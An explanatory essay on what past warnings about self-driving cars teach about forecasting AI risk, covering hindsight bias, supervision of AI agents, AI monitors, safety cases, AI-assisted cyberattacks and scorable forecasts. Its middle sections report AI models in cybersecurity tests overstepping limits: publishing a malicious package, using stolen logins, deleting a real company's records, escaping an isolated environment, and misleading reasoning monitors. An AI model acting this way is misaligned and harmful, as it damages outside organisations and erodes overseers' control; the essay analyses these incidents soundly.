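Hindsight makes the successful warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had ended. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, reports that those people judged the ending they had read to be more likely and changed their minds about which facts in the description mattered. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a later experiment in which people rated the actual outcome 61% likely when they judged with hindsight and 50% likely when asked to set that hindsight aside.

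Hindsight bias is probably real, but the evidence for it is mixed, and its size and even its direction depend on what researchers ask. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on the bias, some of them about accident investigations. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful repetition of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who learned an outcome rated it as *less* foreseeable than before, yet remembered their own expectations as closer to it than they had been.

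Written forecasts protect against faulty memory, but knowing the outcome still changes which facts seem to matter, as Fischhoff also found. In her written testimony, Cummings gave two paragraphs to hacking and other interference and one sentence to the people in the back seat. The longer argument about boredom was in the attached article. A senator reading the testimony in March 2016 might well have thought that attackers were her main concern, while a reader today looks for the warning about inattentive drivers and finds it.

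People also judge a decision by its result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues tested this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 participants, repeating a 1988 experiment that had used 20. The same bias could lead people to overrate Cummings's judgment and underrate that of the people who feared hijackings, given the evidence each had.

Ten warnings are also a very small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all the warnings from those years, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of danger is a little stronger. If the four failures had fallen at random among the ten warnings, there would have been a 1 in 30 chance that they included all three warnings about attackers and coincidences. But that calculation assumes that someone sorted the warnings by kind before learning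 how they turned out, and nobody did.

Finally, a list of warnings leaves out the harms that nobody warned about. A forecaster could have been right about all ten warnings and still not have expected a car to drag a woman toward the curb, or hundreds of cars to stall at dark traffic lights.

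## What the record teaches about forecasting AI risk

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI technologies that people have both warned about and used for a decade. That makes them a tempting reference class (past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out) for AI in general.

### The case for the comparison

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued that the software in these cars works on the same principles as large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both make statistical guesses from their training data, so she expected them to fail in similar ways.

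She thought that removing the driver moves human error from the road into the code, where it is harder to find. Software also goes out of date or encounters situations it was not trained on. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software treated the bus as one of ordinary dimensions and rejected the correct laser data. A precaution that is sensible for one machine can cause trouble when many machines take it at once, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and jammed a street.

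Some of her evidence is now out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues later found a lower rate for Waymo's cars. She also thought the worst a language model could do was "give you nonsense", which stopped being true once developers let the models operate computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use self-driving cars to predict how fast AI will spread and how companies will behave. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software also improved through practice, but this took two decades because each mistake on the road could hurt someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes can do serious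 harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety was part of why some self-driving companies did better commercially than others. Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Uber and Cruise were less careful and left the business. Uber's crash in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco support this argument. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, still sells driver assistance after many deaths.

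### The case against it

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as a precedent, but they also say that AI risk has no useful reference class. These positions are compatible because the history of self-driving cars can suggest how a company will act under pressure without giving the probability of a disaster. Insurers can price car accidents because millions of similar ones have happened, but nobody has a comparable set of AI catastrophes.

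A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also objects to the precedent. The reply accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

General-purpose AI is likely to spread faster than robotaxis. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. They point out that most people used it rarely, so it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Even so, an AI company can release a new model to all its users on the same day, while a robotaxi company must add cars to cover more streets at once. Waymo had only about 4,000 cars six years after opening to the public.

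The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect also depend on users suffering when the software fails. A hospital will wait for a reliable product, but a criminal may be satisfied with a program that fails in nine out of ten break-ins.

The biggest difference between self-driving cars and AI in general is how much harm a single failure could do. A crash harms people in or near the car, whereas a program on the internet can reach computers anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They are more doubtful about *misalignment*, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. The record of self-driving cars can't settle that question, because no car could have caused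 such a catastrophe.

### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing software or searching company files. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day is in much the same position as a driver using Autopilot. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a person who must approve every action will either start to approve actions without checking them or lose out to a competitor with fewer checks.

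Evidence from real use partly supports them. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a study of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them were evidently still watching the agent, though they had stopped checking every step.

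These figures can't show whether people catch the errors that matter, because approving nearly every action is reasonable if almost all of them are harmless. A better test would be to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the supervisors stop, much as Parasuraman's experiment did with a flight simulator.

Cummings and Ryan also warned that people lose skills they don't practise. A 2025 study of Polish clinics found some evidence of this among doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics might explain the drop.

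Some agents already work for longer than anyone could watch closely. In tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, single runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The company didn't discover a January break-in until August, when it searched old records. Developers therefore use other AI systems as monitors, which don't get bored but can be misled. Monitors that read the agent's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because they concluded from it that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

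The warning about inattention therefore seems to apply to AI agents too, though there is much less evidence for this than there is for Tesla. A forecast about human supervisors should include a measured rate at which they catch errors. Assigning someone to watch is weak evidence that errors will be caught, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed.

### Accidents during testing

The long runs were part of a set of cybersecurity tests that went wrong. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

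In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

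In these incidents, as in the Tempe crash, a company went without some safeguards for practical reasons and then depended heavily on one remaining protection. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the tests, and relied on a safety driver. Anthropic, following standard practice, ran its models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and relied on a network without an outside connection.

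The connection does not fully explain what happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had changed its view and concluded that the models discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

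A British government test gives further evidence, because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

Anthropic's testing before release had given no sign of anything this severe. The company had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, but it had never set up a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. As in Tempe, the individual weaknesses were easier to foresee than their combination. The lesson for forecasters is to count testing as exposure, because a forecast that covers only released products leaves out the period when developers have removed some of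 the protections.

After the Tempe crash, most of Uber's rivals carried on testing. AI companies responded differently to a wave of incidents with their models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, discussed the incidents at a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" in September 2026 (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The history of self-driving cars therefore doesn't show that accidents never slow a whole industry.

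### Proving that a model is safe

RAND's formula for driverless cars needed a count of deaths, a count of miles and a human death rate for comparison. Nobody has an equivalent of any of these for a catastrophe caused by AI. As with car hacking, it would take centuries without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 1%, and AI models change far too quickly for that.

Developers therefore argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into claims about what the models can do, how they behave in tests and whether safeguards would stop them. It grades the claims in words, such as "very unlikely" for severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

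METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to training the models to behave well, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

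If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the argument for its safety weakens whenever the developer makes it more capable. Similarly, a test car that never exceeds 25 mph is unlikely to kill anyone, but that is no evidence that its software is safe at 70. Strigini's warning that past driving is informative only if the car stays the same applies even more strongly to AI models.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Outsiders can check much more of Waymo's crash record.

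RAND's main conclusion applies well to AI. Developers can't prove before release that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and they may not be able to prove it afterwards either. Waymo could eventually show that its cars injured people less often than human drivers did, because injuries are common enough to count. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a count of smaller incidents, such as agents entering systems without permission. Such counts are useful, but it's unclear how closely they track the risk of a catastrophe.

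### Attackers who use AI

Recent evidence on AI counts strongly against the idea that people exaggerate the danger from attackers, even though nobody is known to have maliciously hijacked a moving car.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

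The agency described familiar kinds of attack that exploited old weaknesses. Organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks with ordinary good practice. But agents were searching for weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost than before. "A marked rise" gives no rate, so it could mean a modest increase or a very large one.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later attempts to misuse Claude, including for scams, surveillance and influence operations.

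Patrick Lin's reasoning about car bombs helps explain the difference. He asked whether attackers had easier ways to get what they wanted than using self-driving cars, and they did. For data theft and extortion, however, AI is the easier way, because it makes these already profitable crimes cheaper to commit. Lin's question is therefore a better guide than a general rule that people worry too much about attackers.

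Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI often helps defenders more, because they can search their own systems and fix the flaws first. Defenders are doing this. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, noted that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature. Patches also protect only the organisations that install them.

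The dates of the two British announcements are a reason for some caution about drawing conclusions from quiet periods. On 3 November officials said that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements cover slightly different things, but an attack can clearly take weeks to appear in official accounts, so a forecaster who declared the fears unfounded in October would have done so too early.

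### How to write a forecast that others can score

Most warnings about self-driving cars were hard to grade because they lacked a date or a probability. A better forecast includes the event, the deadline, the exposure, the probability and the source that will be used to judge the outcome.

Some recent warnings about AI are already better than those of 2015. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, which gives an event and a deadline. The table shows one way to complete the forecast, with an invented probability.

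| Part | In the headline | In a version that others can score |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure | An attack in which AI agents carry out most of the steps cuts off power, water or hospital care for at least 10,000 people for a day |
| Deadline | Within two years | 30 November 2028 |
| Exposure | Not stated | All British operators that must report serious cyber incidents by law |
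| Probability | Not stated | 30% |
| Deciding source | Not stated | The NCSC's public reports up to November 2029 |

The event needs the most careful definition. Almost every attacker may soon use AI for something, if only to write an email, and "AI-powered" would then rule out almost no attacks. Failed attempts could also make the headline true, though they would matter far less than a hospital losing power. The last row includes an extra year because investigations can be slow.

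When a forecast states the exposure, such as the number of test runs, readers can tell an error in the accident rate from an error in the amount of testing. Suppose someone forecasts four accidents in 100,000 test runs, and eight accidents happen in 200,000 runs. The forecast total was half the actual total, but the forecast rate was exactly right. Without the number of runs, a reader would learn only that the forecaster had been too optimistic.

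A forecast can use words instead of a number if the words have an agreed meaning. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase conventionally means a probability of 80% to 90%. Horne's "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise has no agreed meaning.

For AI, it is particularly hard to choose the source that will decide whether a forecast was right, because the companies hold much of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research, but outsiders can't easily settle the question. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*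 (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

News reports are an imperfect source of data on AI failures. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, inherits the media's biases because it draws on news stories. When a forecast depends on what companies or journalists disclose, it is partly a prediction of what they will disclose, and forecasters should state this.

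The NCSC's forecast could also be self-defeating if organisations respond by fixing their old weaknesses. A forecaster can allow for this by giving two probabilities, such as 30% if operators change nothing and 10% if most of them make a specified set of fixes.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company plans 100,000 cybersecurity test runs next year, all supposedly cut off from the internet. It wants to estimate the damage to outsiders. The basic calculation is:

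expected harm = exposure × probability per unit × severity

The exposure is 100,000 runs. The company could estimate the probability from Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 records of runs that might have had internet access. The search found three incidents, involving six runs. The severity is $500,000 in losses to the victims of each harmful run, a figure invented for this example.

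100,000 × (6 / 141,000) × $500,000 ≈ $2.1 million

The company should expect about four harmful runs, but the probability depends heavily on what it counts as a run. In the British test, 9 of 43 runs affected outsiders, and at that rate the company would expect about 21,000 harmful runs. The British rate is much higher mainly because every one of those runs had a working connection. The test also used only Mythos 5 and counted a broader range of actions.

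It is therefore better to split the probability into the chance that a run is connected by mistake and the chance that a connected run does harm. If 21% of connected runs do harm, the two sets of figures are compatible when about one run in 5,000 is connected. The company can then see that preventing connections and improving the model are separate ways to reduce harm. It can also update one number without changing the other. If a newer model behaves recklessly 30% of the time instead of 80%, as in Anthropic's simulations, the expected number of harmful runs falls from about four to 1.6.

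The calculation treats each run as a separate risk. Suppose all the runs use one company's test software, and there is a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fault that connects every run.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a connection | 1 in 5,000 for each run | 1 in 5,000 for all runs together |
| Average number of harmful runs | About 4 | About 4 |
| Chance of no harmful runs | 1.5% | 99.98% |
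| Harmful runs if a fault occurs | Usually none or one per fault | About 21,000, unless someone stops the tests |

As with faults in a robotaxi fleet, the averages are the same but the dangers are very different. Separate faults will almost certainly cause a few accidents that the company can learn from. A shared fault will probably cause none for years, so the company may conclude that its tests are safe. If the fault does occur, the damage could reach $10.5 billion.

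Even the estimate of average harm is too low if a mass failure makes each case worse. One victim can call in specialists, but thousands of victims on the same day would compete for them, as stalled Waymos competed for remote assistants during the power cut. If that tripled the cost of each harmful run, the expected harm from the shared fault would rise to $6.3 million, three times the estimate based on the cost of a typical accident.

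Anthropic's four incidents look more like the result of one shared fault than of separate ones. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and four of the six runs from the first search attacked the same target. The six runs are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to six. If they count as a single event, standard statistics for rare events imply that the true rate could be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. The estimate of four harmful runs could then be anything from 0.1 to more than 20.

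When many businesses depend on the same AI model, they face the same problem on a larger scale. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers had the same flaws. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in a set of slides that "centralization may be more significant than automation" (Smith, 2023, *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*). A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities for a single accident and for a mass failure, because averaging the two hides the difference.

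### How surveys ask about AI risk

Survey questions about AI risk usually concern much larger harms, and they leave out several parts of a good forecast. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others a narrower question, about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%.

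Those answers can't both be right, because the narrower event is part of the broader one and can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the wording evidently affected the answers, perhaps because naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the more precise question of whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 12% among specialists in AI risk and about 2% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions.

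The forecasting site Metaculus comes closest to defining a clear outcome. Its question on "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on how well an AI answers exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exams are a poor measure of whether AI can do people's jobs, so we would learn little about AI's effects from the result.

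| Question | Event | Deadline | Exposure | Deciding source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None in one version, 100 years in another | Not stated | None |
| Forecasting tournament | More than 10% of people killed within five years | 2100 | Not stated | Death counts, decades from now |
| Metaculus | High exam performance | 2040 | Not relevant | Test results |

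Because the first two questions don't specify exposure, one respondent may assume that companies will soon give AI control of power grids, while another assumes that governments will forbid it. They could then give very different probabilities even if they agree about how dangerous such control would be.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are almost impossible to judge, even when the question is precise. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by 2100, a forecast of 12% will have a Brier score of 0.0144 and a forecast of 2% will have a score of 0.0004. The lower forecast will have the better score, but a single outcome can't show that it was better calibrated, and the outcome will be known far too late to guide anyone now.

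Surveys could add questions about smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. For example, they could ask how many organisations will confirm by the end of 2027 that an AI agent entered their systems without anyone intending it to, and how many times developers will have run agents by then. People who expect a catastrophe and people who doubt it would have to say where their forecasts first differ.

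Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to find and correct bad behavior in low-stakes settings before they trust AI with anything important. People who fear deceptive AI worry that a model could behave well in those same settings and cause harm only once it has more power. Both views are compatible with several quiet years, so their predictions may not differ much at first. The most informative questions would be about whether developers' tests predict what their models later do in real use, which Anthropic's pre-release tests failed to do in 2026.
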